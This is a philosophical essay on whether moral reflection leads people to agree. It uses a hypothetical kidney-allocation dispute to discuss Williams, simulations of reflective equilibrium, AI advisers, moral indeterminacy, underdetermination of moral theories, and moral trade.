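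Scientists who give a piece of evidence too much weight will sooner or later make a prediction that fails. Ines and Omar have no such check on their numbers. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), makes a related contrast between science and ethics, but his does not depend on how much people disagree. He allows that people may one day share an ethical outlook, and asks what would best explain their agreement.

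Suppose surgeons in several countries independently conclude that patients reject kidneys from donors with a certain blood type. The best explanation of their agreement includes the fact that patients do reject them. Now suppose hospitals everywhere come to allocate six kidneys in ten by years of life. Williams would explain this agreement by the history of the societies involved, or by needs their members share. He thinks it would be wrong to say that people agreed because they had discovered how things are.

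Williams accepts that there is ethical knowledge. Words such as "coward", "lie" and "brutality" both describe and evaluate, and he calls the concepts behind them *thick*. People who share a thick concept can apply it to new cases and notice mistakes, and they usually agree. If the committee has the concept of queue-jumping, its members can know that a particular patient jumped the queue. But they may also ask whether it is good to think of a waiting list as a queue. Williams says that to answer that, people have to use very general concepts such as "right", and the facts do not guide their use of those concepts in the way they guide the use of thick ones.

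He compares thick concepts with colours. Creatures with different eyes might not see grass as green, but when we learn how our own eyes work, we also learn why seeing colours reliably helps us find our way around. A good explanation of how a society acquired the concept of queue-jumping would show that the concept helps people to live in that society, but not whether their way of life is better than others, which is what the committee would want to know.

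Parfit hoped that people might one day agree about ethics as they do about mathematics, where it is also doubtful that an independent reality explains the agreement. Williams rejects the comparison. Any consistent piece of mathematics can belong to the subject, however useless it is, so mathematicians can accept several geometries in which parallel lines behave differently. But consistent ethical outlooks can conflict over what to do. A committee that accepted both eight and three as its rule could not decide how to allocate half of its kidneys.

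Williams thinks the only intelligible way to make ethics objective would be to show that human nature makes one kind of life best. He doubts this will work. Every society restricts killing, injury and lying, but the restrictions take very different forms. Aristotle's list of virtues is very different from any list people would write today, and some forms of human excellence cannot be combined in one life. Human nature may therefore rule out some ways of living without making any one of the rest best.

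Williams's account of science depends on what he calls the *absolute conception*, a description of the world that any investigators could reach, even if their senses were very unlike ours. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Hilary Putnam objects that some laws apply to things only under descriptions that physics lacks. For example, nobody can define supply and demand in the language of physics, so nobody can ask a physicist to explain how they are related. Scientists' beliefs and theories may be similar, and Williams accepts that we may have to explain them partly in terms that only creatures like us would use. A defender of moral truth could then argue that explanations of ethical agreement may use such terms too, and say that people turned against slavery partly because it was wrong.

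This reply weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it. It is hard to explain why doctors agree that a kidney is diseased without mentioning the disease, and much easier to explain why a committee voted for six without supposing that six is correct. Even if Williams is right, Ines and Omar may not stay divided. He removes only one reason to expect them to agree, which is that moral facts would lead them both to the same answer.

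### A simulation of people who reflect alone

Smith imagined two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each reached reflective equilibrium and still disagreed. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a computer simulation to study how often this would happen to people who reflected separately.

Each simulated person, or agent, has to sort 32 cases into those it accepts and those it rejects. A case is a set of yes-or-no answers about five features. For the kidney committee, the cases might be types of patient, and accepting a case might mean giving that type priority. An agent's rule consists of a model case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which an accepted case may differ from the model. With a tolerance of one, the rule covers the model and the five cases that differ from it in a single feature. The 32 possible models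 and four levels of tolerance give 128 possible rules, and an agent could end up with any of them. Two agents given rules at random would have less than one chance in a hundred of getting the same one.

Some cases also come with an intuition, which is a label of "accept" or "reject". The agent considers one case at a time and follows its rule unless an intuition conflicts with it. When they conflict, the agent ignores the intuition, puts the case aside for later, changes its model case, or changes its tolerance. One type of agent mostly changes its model case and another mostly changes its tolerance, each using its favourite method at least nine times in ten. A third type picks a method at random each time.

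Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their simulation so that each agent could easily reach equilibrium. An agent never reverses a verdict, and it drops its intuition about any case it has put aside. When it changes its model, it changes as few features as possible. Every agent is therefore certain to end with a rule that fits all its verdicts. Each group had ten agents, so it could finish with anything from one shared rule to ten different ones.

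| What the ten agents shared | How many different rules they ended with |
|---|---|
| Little, and they began with different rules | Close to ten on average |
| The rule they began with | Fewer, but more as the share of cases with intuitions rose |
| The same, plus a ranking of features by importance | Slightly fewer again |
| The same, plus the order of cases, the share of cases with intuitions, and how they tended to handle conflicts | Few, if they mostly kept to one method; more, if they chose methods at random |
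| The rule they began with, and intuitions that all followed one key feature | Consistently few, but only if no more than about a tenth of cases had intuitions |

The starting rule mattered a great deal. On average, groups that began with different rules did worse in their best condition than groups with a common rule did in their worst. Agents who changed their tolerance ended with fewer rules than agents who changed their model, because they had fewer changes to choose from, but some became so strict that they accepted no cases. Disagreements were usually large. Even when agents began with the same rule and saw the cases in the same order, their final rules usually did not overlap substantially.

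#### Why agents with the same starting point can part

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that people who reflect impeccably may still disagree because they start from different places. The simulation supports this, but it also shows that people who start from the same place can end up disagreeing, because a conflict may have more than one acceptable resolution.

This example is adapted from Baumgaertner and Lassiter, with four features instead of five. Two agents have the same model of a patient who deserves priority: she has waited a long time, would gain many years, has young children, and has never had a transplant. Their rule gives priority to patients who differ from the model in at most one feature. They then meet a patient who would gain many years and has young children, but who has not waited long and has had a transplant. The rule excludes her because she differs in two features,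 but both agents intuitively feel she deserves priority. Each changes one feature of the model, which is enough to include her. The first agent's model patient now has a short wait, and the second's has had a transplant.

The next patient has waited a long time, would gain many years, has no children and has had a transplant. She differs from the first agent's model in three features and from the second agent's in one, so the first rejects her and the second accepts her, and neither has made a mistake. Since agents never reverse a verdict, each decision also limits how that agent can change its model later.

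More intuitions led to more disagreement because each one could conflict with the rule, and each conflict was another chance for two agents to choose differently. Even if Ines and Omar had begun with the same opinion, they might have ended up at eight and three because they met patients in a different order or responded differently to the first hard case.

#### What the simulation leaves out

Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people, who reason less well than their agents, should find it even harder to agree. But they chose their simplifications to help each agent reach an equilibrium, and these may have made it harder for different agents to reach the same one. For example, the agents cannot reverse a verdict, whereas a real person who noticed that her conclusions depended on which patient she happened to meet first could go back and reconsider. The intuitions are also arbitrary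 in most runs, so the agents have nothing to discover. Good reasons may tend to correct people's intuitions, but the simulation does not include that process.

The agents also never talk to each other. Some rank the features the same way, but they don't learn each other's rules or verdicts. Since real communities do sometimes reach a shared equilibrium, Baumgaertner and Lassiter infer that interaction probably helps them do it. They suspect that agents who exchanged information would agree more quickly and reliably, and that a few influential agents would reduce the number of final rules. They left testing these ideas for later work.

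Judging by their examples, interaction could produce agreement in different ways. Judges follow earlier decisions, so one court's choice limits what the next can do. A philosophy teacher may tell students which answer to a thought experiment most people accept, which nudges them toward it. Precedent can make the law consistent without convincing anyone that the first decision was right, and students who adopt an answer because it is popular are conforming. If Ines and Omar came to agree in such ways, they would not have found better reasons than the solitary agents had.

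#### A model in which people can reconsider

Beisbart, Betz and Brun had already built a different model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Their agent knows from the start all the sentences that bear on a topic and which of them follow from which. It begins with some commitments, then repeatedly chooses the best theory for its commitments and the best commitments for its theory. It judges what is best by how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how much the theory explains with few principles, and how faithful the commitments are to the initial ones. Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops. Unlike Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents, theirs can give up earlier judgements, has no separate intuitions, and never has to deal with cases one by one.

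Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used this second model to study agreement. He generated 13,000 sets of arguments at random and gave each set to two agents with different starting commitments. The agents did not always end with the same view, partly because the model picks at random between equally good changes. But reflection increased agreement overall. Freivogel concludes that the method can justify several views, but not just any view.

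Freivogel's result is the best reply to Baumgaertner and Lassiter, since it shows that reflection can bring people closer even if they never meet. But both agents in each pair accepted the same arguments and weighted the three standards in the same way. Faithfulness to their original commitments counted for only a tenth of the total, so they had little reason to hold on to the opinions that divided them. Freivogel chose these weights because they helped agents reach full equilibrium. Ines and Omar might disagree about how to reflect as well as about kidneys. She might think that a good theory should respect her firmest judgements about patients, while he prefers a simpler theory that overrides some of them.

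### Reflection with very capable AI advisers

AI advisers might one day give real people something close to the unlimited time and flawless logic of simulated agents. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill say they expect AI eventually to reason about ethics better than any human. It could correct people's factual mistakes, which cause much apparent moral disagreement, and simulate what each person would think after millions of years of reflection. They still doubt that most people would come to share an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it.

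People already agree widely that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people can agree on this even if their basic values differ, because such things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters will both want to cure diseases. But with enough technology, the first might want to turn people into beings in constant bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. The second might think this was no improvement, or even a loss.

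This shows that agreement about means is poor evidence of agreement about ends, but people do seem to agree about some ends. Almost everyone who opposes torturing people for fun objects to the torture itself, not merely to its inefficiency. Omar and Ines both think that respecting people's turns matters in itself, though they disagree about how much.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that pressure to conform produces some of today's agreement. People with unusual moral views risk disapproval and may find it harder to trade or cooperate with others. The Mormon Church, for example, defended polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If people no longer needed one another's approval, their moral views might diverge.

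But pressure to conform can also keep people divided. The Mormons of 1880 had reason to conform to their church as well as to the government, and members of a political party today may defend its policies mainly because their friends do. Without such pressure, some people would stop agreeing with the rest of their society, while others would be free to admit that their opponents were right. We can't tell which effect would be larger just from knowing that the pressure exists.

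There are good grounds for doubting that people would act on the results of ideal reflection, but these do not show that the results would differ from person to person. AI advisers would help only people who wanted their advice. Politicians usually appoint advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their aims rather than whether to have different ones. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that after centuries of reflection she would give the money to strangers, but she will probably buy the present anyway. An adviser could explain its reasons, but convincing people might be as hard as convincing a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters.

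Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that careful reasoning would leave people divided mainly because reflection would have to settle so many questions. If there are no moral facts independent of what people think, everyone has to decide how to resolve conflicts among their own values, how much to trust their intuitions compared with a simple theory, and how far to let reflection take them from their starting views. Much the same choices divided Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents, and Freivogel settled them by giving all his agents the same standards. Even two people who both became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

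That is an unusually strict test of agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill use it because they believe that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, so a small difference in values could waste most of the future's potential value. They are more hopeful that people with different values could trade. The kidney committee needs much less agreement. If reflection brought Ines to seven and Omar to six, they would fail the strict test but would have resolved four fifths of their original disagreement.

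### Whether reasons pull people together

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in their essay that people have hardly begun to reflect. They compare moral reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. If moral reflection works this way, people agree as much as they do now because none of them has reflected much.

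A simple example shows what this view assumes. Suppose two people start together on a straight road and each toss a coin before every step to choose a direction. If each step is one metre long, the typical distance between them after *n* steps is √(2*n*) metres. That is about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000, and it keeps growing.

Suppose there is a tree by the road, and before each random step both people move a tenth of the way toward it. The typical distance between them never grows beyond about three metres. If one of them started a kilometre away, they would be just as close after 100 steps, because the original distance shrinks by a tenth each time. If they moved only a hundredth of the way each time, the typical distance would eventually settle at about ten metres. So a weak pull in the same direction is enough to stop people from drifting apart, provided they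 have time to respond to it. But if each person had a different tree, they would end up about as far apart as the trees.

People who expect agreement, such as Parfit, think that moral reasons pull people toward the same views, like the single tree. The random walk leaves out this pull, so it describes what would happen if they were wrong but gives no evidence that they are. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that a pull would change the outcome, and say that something about the world would have to draw different beings toward the same views. For example, the arguments for the correct view might be much stronger, or having a good experience might incline anyone to believe that it is good. They think such a pull would probably affect aliens and AI systems as well as humans. They recommend acting mainly on the assumption that it exists, partly because they think people could do more good if it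 does.

Those who believe in a common pull also need evidence for it. The decline of support for slavery might be an example, but Smith's critics showed how hard it is to separate the effect of good arguments from other causes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's results give another reason for caution. When they made all the intuitions follow one key feature, a rough equivalent of the tree, this helped the agents agree only if few cases had intuitions. When more cases did, the agents' separate choices outweighed this effect.

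The pull may also be stronger on some questions than on others. It could lead nearly everyone to reject torture for fun and still be too weak to determine how many kidneys to allocate by waiting time. Researchers could test for it in the kidney case by giving the same files and arguments to many people who started from different numbers and asking them to reflect separately. If their answers moved closer together, pressure from one another could not be the cause, although a similar upbringing might be. Answers that stayed apart or spread out would be evidence against a strong common pull, at least on questions about how to weigh one good against another.

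## The view that the available reasons do not fix one answer

If researchers ran that experiment, the people who reflected separately on the kidney files might finish as far apart as they started. That result would not show whether they had all missed a consideration that would have brought them together or had already found every relevant one. Pettit and Smith allowed that evidence can be too weak to settle a dispute, and Rawls's burdens of judgment help to explain why people find evidence hard to assess. But a question can have an answer that nobody has found yet, and people can argue for years without knowing whether theirs has one.

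### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Ines and Omar have argued for six months and are still at eight and three. Suppose the hospital once wrote to everyone on the list, promising that those who had waited longest would come first, and neither Ines nor Omar knows this. The letters are in a filing cabinet in the basement. If Ines read one, she would agree to three at once. A decisive reason exists, and they would do well to keep looking, although they don't know what they are looking for.

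Now suppose there are no letters, and everything they could find out supports eight and three equally well. This is a case of underdetermination, in which one of the two numbers may still be right but they cannot discover which.

It may instead be that nothing makes either number right. This is moral indeterminacy. Even someone who knew every fact could not name the correct number, because there would not be one. J. Robert G. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, draws a similar contrast. Sometimes there is something a person ought to do but she can't find out what it is, and sometimes it is indeterminate what she ought to do. (He is not the Bernard Williams who compared ethics with science.)

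Finally, suppose Ines and Omar both come to judge that six is right, but for different reasons. She thinks six does the most good, once she counts the misery of a long wait. He thinks patients have a claim to their turn, which the hospital may override only when somebody else would gain a great deal.

| Situation | Could more inquiry settle the dispute? | Do they agree what to do? |
|---|---|---|
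| Nobody has found the decisive reason | Yes, if somebody finds it | No |
| The available reasons support both numbers equally | Only if new reasons become available | No |
| No fact makes either number right | No, though it might reveal that there is no such fact | No |
| Both favour six, on different grounds | Perhaps not | Yes |

As long as they remain at eight and three, their meeting minutes could be identical whichever of the first three rows was true.

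### Gaps in morality

Some moral realists welcome the idea that certain moral questions have no answer. Russ Shafer-Landau proposed in the 1990s that morality could be objective and still have gaps. Most moral questions would have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, but some would have no answer at all.

A series of small changes shows how a gap could arise. Ruth has waited ten years for a kidney. Another patient has waited one year, and would gain one day more from the kidney than Ruth would. Ines and Omar agree that it would be wrong to pass over Ruth for one extra day, but right if the other patient would gain thirty years more. If the difference grows by one day at a time, the answer has changed from wrong to right after about eleven thousand steps, but it is hard to believe that any single day changed it. In the borderline cases, passing over Ruth seems neither definitely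 wrong nor definitely right. Dougherty's *Vague Value* treats vagueness about properties that come in degrees as one of the standard kinds of ethical vagueness.

This gives realists an answer to Wiggins's thought that people in favourable circumstances will agree on what is true. If there is no truth about whether to pass over Ruth for twelve extra years, there is no reason to expect agreement about it. Two ideal inquirers could differ over Ruth and still agree that torturing people for fun is wrong. A realist can accept this and say that any other disagreement that would survive ideal reflection is also about a question with no true answer.

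It is less clear that ideal inquirers would disagree, even about a case in a gap. If they knew everything relevant, they would presumably know, and agree, that the case was borderline. Anyone who insisted that passing over Ruth was wrong would be claiming more than the facts support. Shafer-Landau's defenders can reply that the edges of the gap are vague too, since no particular day turns a clear case into a borderline one. Ideal inquirers might therefore disagree about whether a case near an edge is borderline. But in the middle of the gap, they should agree that there is no answer. So the proposal better explains why ideal inquirers might hesitate than why they might confidently hold opposite views.

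In many real disputes, both sides are confident. People who think abortion is murder don't regard it as a borderline case, and neither do most of their opponents. To cover both Ines and Omar, the gap would have to stretch from three to eight, which is six of the eleven possible ways to divide the kidneys. That is wide, though perhaps not absurd when people are comparing such different goods. Vasile (2011) examines this defence of objective morality at length in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy* and argues that it has difficulties of its own.

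The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin doubted that gaps are as easy to establish as people suppose. He argued that when the arguments for eight and the arguments for three both fail to convince, we are left only with uncertainty. "There is no right answer" is a further claim about the kidneys, and Omar would need as good an argument for it as Ines needs for eight. Dworkin seems right that failed arguments are not enough to establish a gap. This does not show that there are no gaps, because the series about Ruth is a separate argument that one exists.

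People can resist that argument too, by holding, as some philosophers do, that vague words have exact boundaries nobody can discover. On that view, one particular day makes the difference between wronging Ruth and not wronging her, but we can never know which day it is, so the apparent indeterminacy is really permanent ignorance. Hardly anyone finds this easy to believe, but it keeps the logic simple. A few philosophers take the opposite view and doubt that moral questions ever have determinate answers.

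If the vagueness comes only from the word "wrong", the committee could remove it by choosing a more exact meaning, as researchers testing a hair tonic might decide who counts as bald. But Ruth would have good reason to complain if the committee claimed to have solved the problem by redefining a word, because her claim to the kidney doesn't seem to depend on how people talk. A realist who agrees may have to say that the moral facts themselves are vague, which is a stranger idea than vague language.

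Gaps are also different from freedom of choice. Dougherty mentions duties such as the duty to help others, which requires some help but no particular act. If the duty to the patients is like that, both eight and three may be permissible. It would then be a fact that either number will do, and Ines would be mistaken if she called three wrong.

### Theories that agree on every verdict

Ines and Omar disagree about what to do. Philosophers who defend rival moral theories are usually thought to disagree about both what to do and why. In *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (2025), Marius Baumann asks what follows if they disagree only about why.

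Baumann takes the idea from the philosophy of science. In the sixteenth century, astronomers could explain the planets' movements with either the Earth or the Sun at the centre. Following the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, philosophers have debated how often two theories fit all the observations equally well but contradict each other about what produces them. In Baumann's analogy, judgements about particular cases take the place of observations. Two moral theories might imply the same verdict about every act but give incompatible explanations of what makes acts right or wrong. Franz Dietrich and Christian List noted the parallel in 2017, and Baumann develops it at length.

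Baumann supposes that people have settled every verdict, unlike in Ruth's case, where the verdict itself is missing. The choice of theory is still open because more than one theory fits those verdicts.

His main example is Parfit's *On What Matters*. Parfit considered three traditions, and improved each of them before comparing them:

- Kantians, in his version, hold that everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal.
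- Rule consequentialists hold that everyone ought to follow the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.
- Contractualists hold that everyone ought to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Parfit argued that these are the same principles. Very roughly, he thought that everyone has enough reason to choose the principles that would make things go best, even people who would lose by them, and that nobody has enough reason to choose any others if everyone must choose the same ones. He thought a similar argument showed that nobody could reasonably reject those principles. He called the result the *Triple Theory*.

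Much depends on whether the people who would lose under a principle could accept it. If the principle that made things go best would leave one patient to die so that others could gain more years, Parfit has to claim that she could rationally choose that principle. Many of his critics think she could reasonably reject it. If they are right, at least two of the traditions disagree again.

Parfit hoped his argument would protect moral realism from the argument from disagreement, since the best theories would no longer differ about what to do. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, replied that the theories would still differ about what makes acts wrong. If the hospital breaks its promise to a patient, a Kantian will say the act is wrong because not everyone could will a principle that allowed it, while a rule consequentialist will say it is wrong because accepting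 such a principle would have bad effects. Parfit could combine the three tests into one theory, but he would still have to say which of them explains why an act is wrong, or why none needs to.

### Turning one theory into another

Parfit's argument covers three theories, but a group of philosophers has proposed a recipe meant to work on almost any theory. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. In 1993, James Dreier described what he called *consequentializing*, which means treating whatever matters about an act under a rival theory as part of the act's outcome.

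*Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of Baumann's book, discusses a case in which Petra has made a promise. If she breaks it, Rolf will be able to keep two promises of his own that he will otherwise have to break. The three promises are equally important. On many non-consequentialist theories, Petra ought to keep her promise anyway, because it is her own.

To reach the same verdict, the consequentialist first counts a broken promise as a bad part of the outcome in itself, apart from any harm it causes. But this isn't enough, because it still implies that Petra ought to break her promise, which is the wrong verdict. If each broken promise is bad to degree one, the outcome is bad to degree two if she keeps her word and only to degree one if she breaks it.

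The consequentialist might declare that Petra's promise matters more than Rolf's, so that breaking it is bad to degree three. Petra then ought to keep it. But suppose Rolf must choose instead, and breaking his two promises would enable Petra to keep hers. Breaking both of his promises is bad to degree two and letting her break hers is bad to degree three, so he ought to break both. The theory the consequentialist is copying also forbids that.

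The second step gives each person a separate scale. On Petra's scale, a broken promise of her own is bad to degree three, and anyone else's is bad to degree one. On Rolf's scale, his own promises have the extra weight.

| Petra's choice | Whose promises get broken | Badness on a common scale | Badness on Petra's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her promise | Rolf's two | 2 | 2 |
| Break her promise | Petra's one | 1 | 3 |

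Petra now ought to keep her word, and by the same reasoning Rolf ought to keep his. An outcome that is better relative to Petra need not be better *for* her. She may gain nothing from keeping her promise, but keeping it is better from her standpoint because the promise is hers.

With a weight of three, Petra ought to break her promise if that would let Rolf keep four. A theory that forbids this needs a larger weight, and an absolute ban needs an infinite one. Petra might also be able to break one promise today to keep two of her own next year, which on her scale would replace a loss of six with a loss of three. Most theories that forbid promise-breaking forbid this too, so the scale has to give extra weight to promises she would be breaking *now*. Philosophers still dispute whether such adjustments can reproduce every plausible theory.

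The recipe also works in reverse. One can list every act that a consequentialist theory requires or forbids, and present the list as commands that don't mention outcomes. The list would be absurdly long, but one could shorten it by grouping similar acts under general duties, which can outweigh one another, and then adding a principle to explain those duties. For example, a Kantian could ​give utilitarian verdicts an explanation that is Kantian in form by saying that we treat humanity as an end in itself only if we give everyone's interests equal consideration in maximising total well-being.

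Dreier suggests that the original theory and its copy are one theory in two notations. Quine had made a similar point about science. If somebody swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book would seem to contradict the old one, but nobody would think that the two described the world differently.

Baumann replies that we understand what a good outcome is before we adopt any moral theory, whereas we know about electrons only through physics. So saying that Petra must keep her promise because the outcome is better is a different claim from saying that she must keep it because she gave her word. He seems right about ordinary goodness, but it is harder to agree with him about goodness relative to Petra. If "better relative to Petra" is only a way of saying what Petra ought to bring about, it can't explain why she ought to bring it about. In that case,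 Dreier's conclusion looks plausible for the theories that the recipe produces.

### A sceptical argument and a reply

If the theories really are rivals, people have to decide which to believe. In the chapter *Skeptical Repercussions*, Baumann adapts a well-known argument against scientific realism:

1. Even our best moral theories have rivals that imply the same verdicts.
2. Some of these rivals are equally believable.
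3. When two rival theories are equally believable, we should not believe either.
4. So we should not believe even our best moral theories.

He thinks the argument is at least as strong in ethics as in science. Scientists have many theories about different subjects, so a sceptic has to find good rivals to many of them. A complete moral theory would cover every moral question, so the sceptic needs only one good rival to the best theory.

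The most obvious objection is to the second premise. Scientists also prefer theories that are simple and don't seem ad hoc. Kepler's ellipses gave a simpler picture of planetary motion than the circles upon circles they replaced, and later evidence supported his choice. Baumann doubts that simplicity has ever settled a comparable question in ethics. Consequentialists say that their theory is simpler, and their opponents answer that morality is complicated. Consequentialists also argue that it can't be wrong to do what has the best outcome, while their opponents object that outcomes are the wrong kind of reason for keeping a promise. Nobody knows how to weigh these two considerations against each other.

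Still, the second premise is weaker for theories made by the recipe than for Parfit's three. The idea about outcomes is attractive because it seems strange to forbid people to make the world better. But by acting on the new theory, Petra leaves the world with two broken promises instead of one. Reaching this verdict means giving up much of what made consequentialism appealing, so the new theory is probably not as believable as the one it copies.

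The best reply accepts the first two premises but holds that we can still believe what all the good theories imply. If they all imply that Petra ought to keep her promise, we can believe that she ought to and leave open why. Baumann considers this reply in an earlier article and gives two answers. First, agreement among the theories adds no support to the verdict, because at most one of them is true and a false theory gives it no support. Second, the reply concedes too much. A philosopher of science who believes only what theories imply about observable things counts as an *anti*-realist, so someone who believes only the verdicts of ethical theories should perhaps count as an anti-realist about ethics.

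The first answer seems too quick. Suppose Ines is sure that one of Parfit's three theories is true and thinks each equally likely. If two of them forbid an act, she should be two-thirds confident that it is wrong. If Parfit then convinces her that the third forbids it too, she should be certain, even without knowing which theories are false. Baumann's answer works much better against theories built to match. A consequentialist copy of a theory about promises will agree with the original whatever the original implies, so its agreement adds no independent evidence.

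The second answer is partly about what counts as realism. Baumann compares someone who is content with moral verdicts, without knowing which theory explains them, to an astronomer who announces that either the Earth or the Sun is at the centre. No astronomer would have been satisfied with that. But people who disagreed about the centre could still agree, correctly, on when the next eclipse would be. Likewise, a person may know that torture for fun is wrong without knowing which theory explains why. Not knowing the theory would be an important loss for philosophers, but it would matter much less to people deciding how to act.

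This is the main practical difference between the two problems. If Baumann is right, a committee made up of a Kantian, a rule consequentialist and a contractualist could agree on how to allocate every kidney while disagreeing about the reasons. Indeterminacy affects the allocation itself. If no fact makes either eight or three correct, the members have no correct answer to agree on, so they must find some other way to choose before they can agree.

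For the same reason, the recipe doesn't help Ines and Omar. A consequentialist could give waiting time enough weight to make three kidneys the best outcome, or give it less and make eight the best. Both views would then have a consequentialist version, and the two versions would still disagree.

### What people may do when they suspect that reasons have run out

Ines could keep her opinion and accept that Omar may keep his. Some relativists have developed this idea into a theory of *faultless disagreement*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version, Ines affirms and Omar denies the same claim, but its truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. The claim that eight is right is true by Ines's standards and false by Omar's, so they do disagree, but neither need be mistaken. The theory describes one kind of tolerance well. It would also allow JoJo, the dictator's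 son, to be faultless by his own standards, so anyone who adopts it has to be willing to go on judging him by their own standards.

Someone who thinks there is one truth for everyone will find it harder to justify keeping her opinion when others disagree. Baumann, drawing on Crispin Wright, argues that she would be claiming knowledge that equally capable people might never be able to get. Such a claim makes sense in science. There may be an even number of stars in the universe although nobody can count them, and somebody with a better telescope may know what others can't. Baumann thinks ethics contains nothing so remote, because it concerns our everyday lives. But people also experience different parts of everyday life. Omar's years on the dialysis ward give him some excuse for keeping his opinion. He has less excuse if he has described those years as well as anyone can and Ines is still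 not persuaded.

When the available reasons do not fix one answer, people could suspend judgement. This does little harm in theoretical disputes, since few people urgently need to know whether Kant was right. But people deciding who should receive a kidney would still have to choose. J. Robert G. Williams calls the task of guiding people in such cases the *Decision Ought Challenge*. Even when it is indeterminate what an agent ought to do, she has to do something, and a theory should provide some guidance.

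The committee could adopt a rule of six, or a scheme that gives points for years gained and years waited, without agreeing on what justifies it. Sunstein observed that lawyers constantly reach agreements of this kind. The committee's agreement could be a compromise, or a consensus on the rule alone.

Such agreements are less secure than the agreement between Baumann's theories, which match in every possible case. Ines and Omar have agreed only about the cases they have thought of. Suppose a patient leaves the list for two years to look after her mother and then returns. Ines thinks waiting matters because of the misery it causes, so on her view the committee should count the two years, which the patient spent on dialysis. Omar thinks it matters because patients are entitled to their turn, so on his view she may have given up her place. Their rule doesn't cover her, and to extend it they would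 have to discuss the grounds they had agreed to set aside.

They could also vote or draw lots. If five of the nine members favour eight and four favour three, a monthly vote will always produce eight, and the minority will never get its number. A monthly lottery that gave each member's number an equal chance would produce eight in five months out of nine on average, and three in the other four. The long-run average would be about 5.8 kidneys, close to a fixed rule of six. But under the lottery some members think each month's number is exactly right and others think it badly wrong, while under the rule everyone may think it slightly wrong every month. People who regard small departures from the right number as minor and large ones as terrible will prefer the rule.

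Drawing lots seems most appropriate when the reasons really are balanced or there is no fact to find, because no other choice would be better founded. If there is still evidence to find, such as letters in the basement, drawing lots means giving up too soon.

### Moral trade

The committee decides other things besides kidneys, and its members care more about some than others. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss *moral trade*, in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. In one example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. Both think the world is better for it, and neither has to change their opinion.

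Suppose the committee also has some money, which Omar wants to spend on travel for rural patients and Ines on a research nurse. Ines values getting her way completely at 8 points on the kidneys and 2 on the money. Omar values getting his way completely at 4 points on the kidneys and 9 on the money. If they split both issues evenly and each gets half their points, Ines has 5 and Omar has 6.5. If Ines decides about the kidneys and Omar decides about the money, she has 8 and he has 9.

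The gains can be much larger if people value very different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which most people want a pleasant human society and a minority want the greatest total well-being. The majority could have our galaxy and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. One use of resources may also serve two views. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

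Trade helps less when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two people who care above all about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Nobody can allocate the same kidney by both rules, for example, so Ines and Omar can trade only if they bring in something besides the kidneys. Institutions also matter, because if the majority can ban whatever it does not value, a minority that values it highly may never get the chance to bargain.

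Threats could undo the gains, because a person who knows what others care about can threaten to destroy it as well as offer to provide it. Suppose a third member doesn't mind if organs go to waste, but learns how much it matters to Ines. He threatens to block the monthly vote unless she supports a project she thinks is worthless. If she gives in, she can't use that support for something better. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, ten kidneys spoil. Either way, the outcome is worse by her standards than if he had never joined.

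Threats can do great damage even if they rarely succeed. Ines gained three points from trading with Omar compared with splitting everything. If she would lose sixty points from a month of spoiled kidneys, a one-in-twenty chance of that cancels the gain. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue similarly about the future as a whole. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce, so spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value that trade creates. They add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so may lose most of what they have to people who are. They are unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this.

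Trade also faces a moral objection, even without threats. Ines and Omar would be exchanging kidney priority for bus fares, and the patients who lose out would have no part in the bargain. If Omar is right that patients have a claim to their turn, that claim isn't obviously his to trade. The objection is weaker if the reasons leave both numbers open, because then no patient has a definite claim that the trade overrides.

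### Whether reasons have run out, or only patience

People who are tired of arguing have a motive to believe that there is nothing left to argue about. If a new committee read the same files, heard the same arguments and divided in the same way, tiredness would not explain the division. But both committees could have overlooked the same evidence, such as letters in a basement.

A group's past meetings give some evidence of whether its members will find more reasons. If every meeting still produces a consideration that someone finds new, there are probably more to come, but if the last five produced none, the members have reason to expect little from a sixth. This is weaker evidence of what someone with a different life might notice, and almost no evidence of whether there is a fact of the matter.

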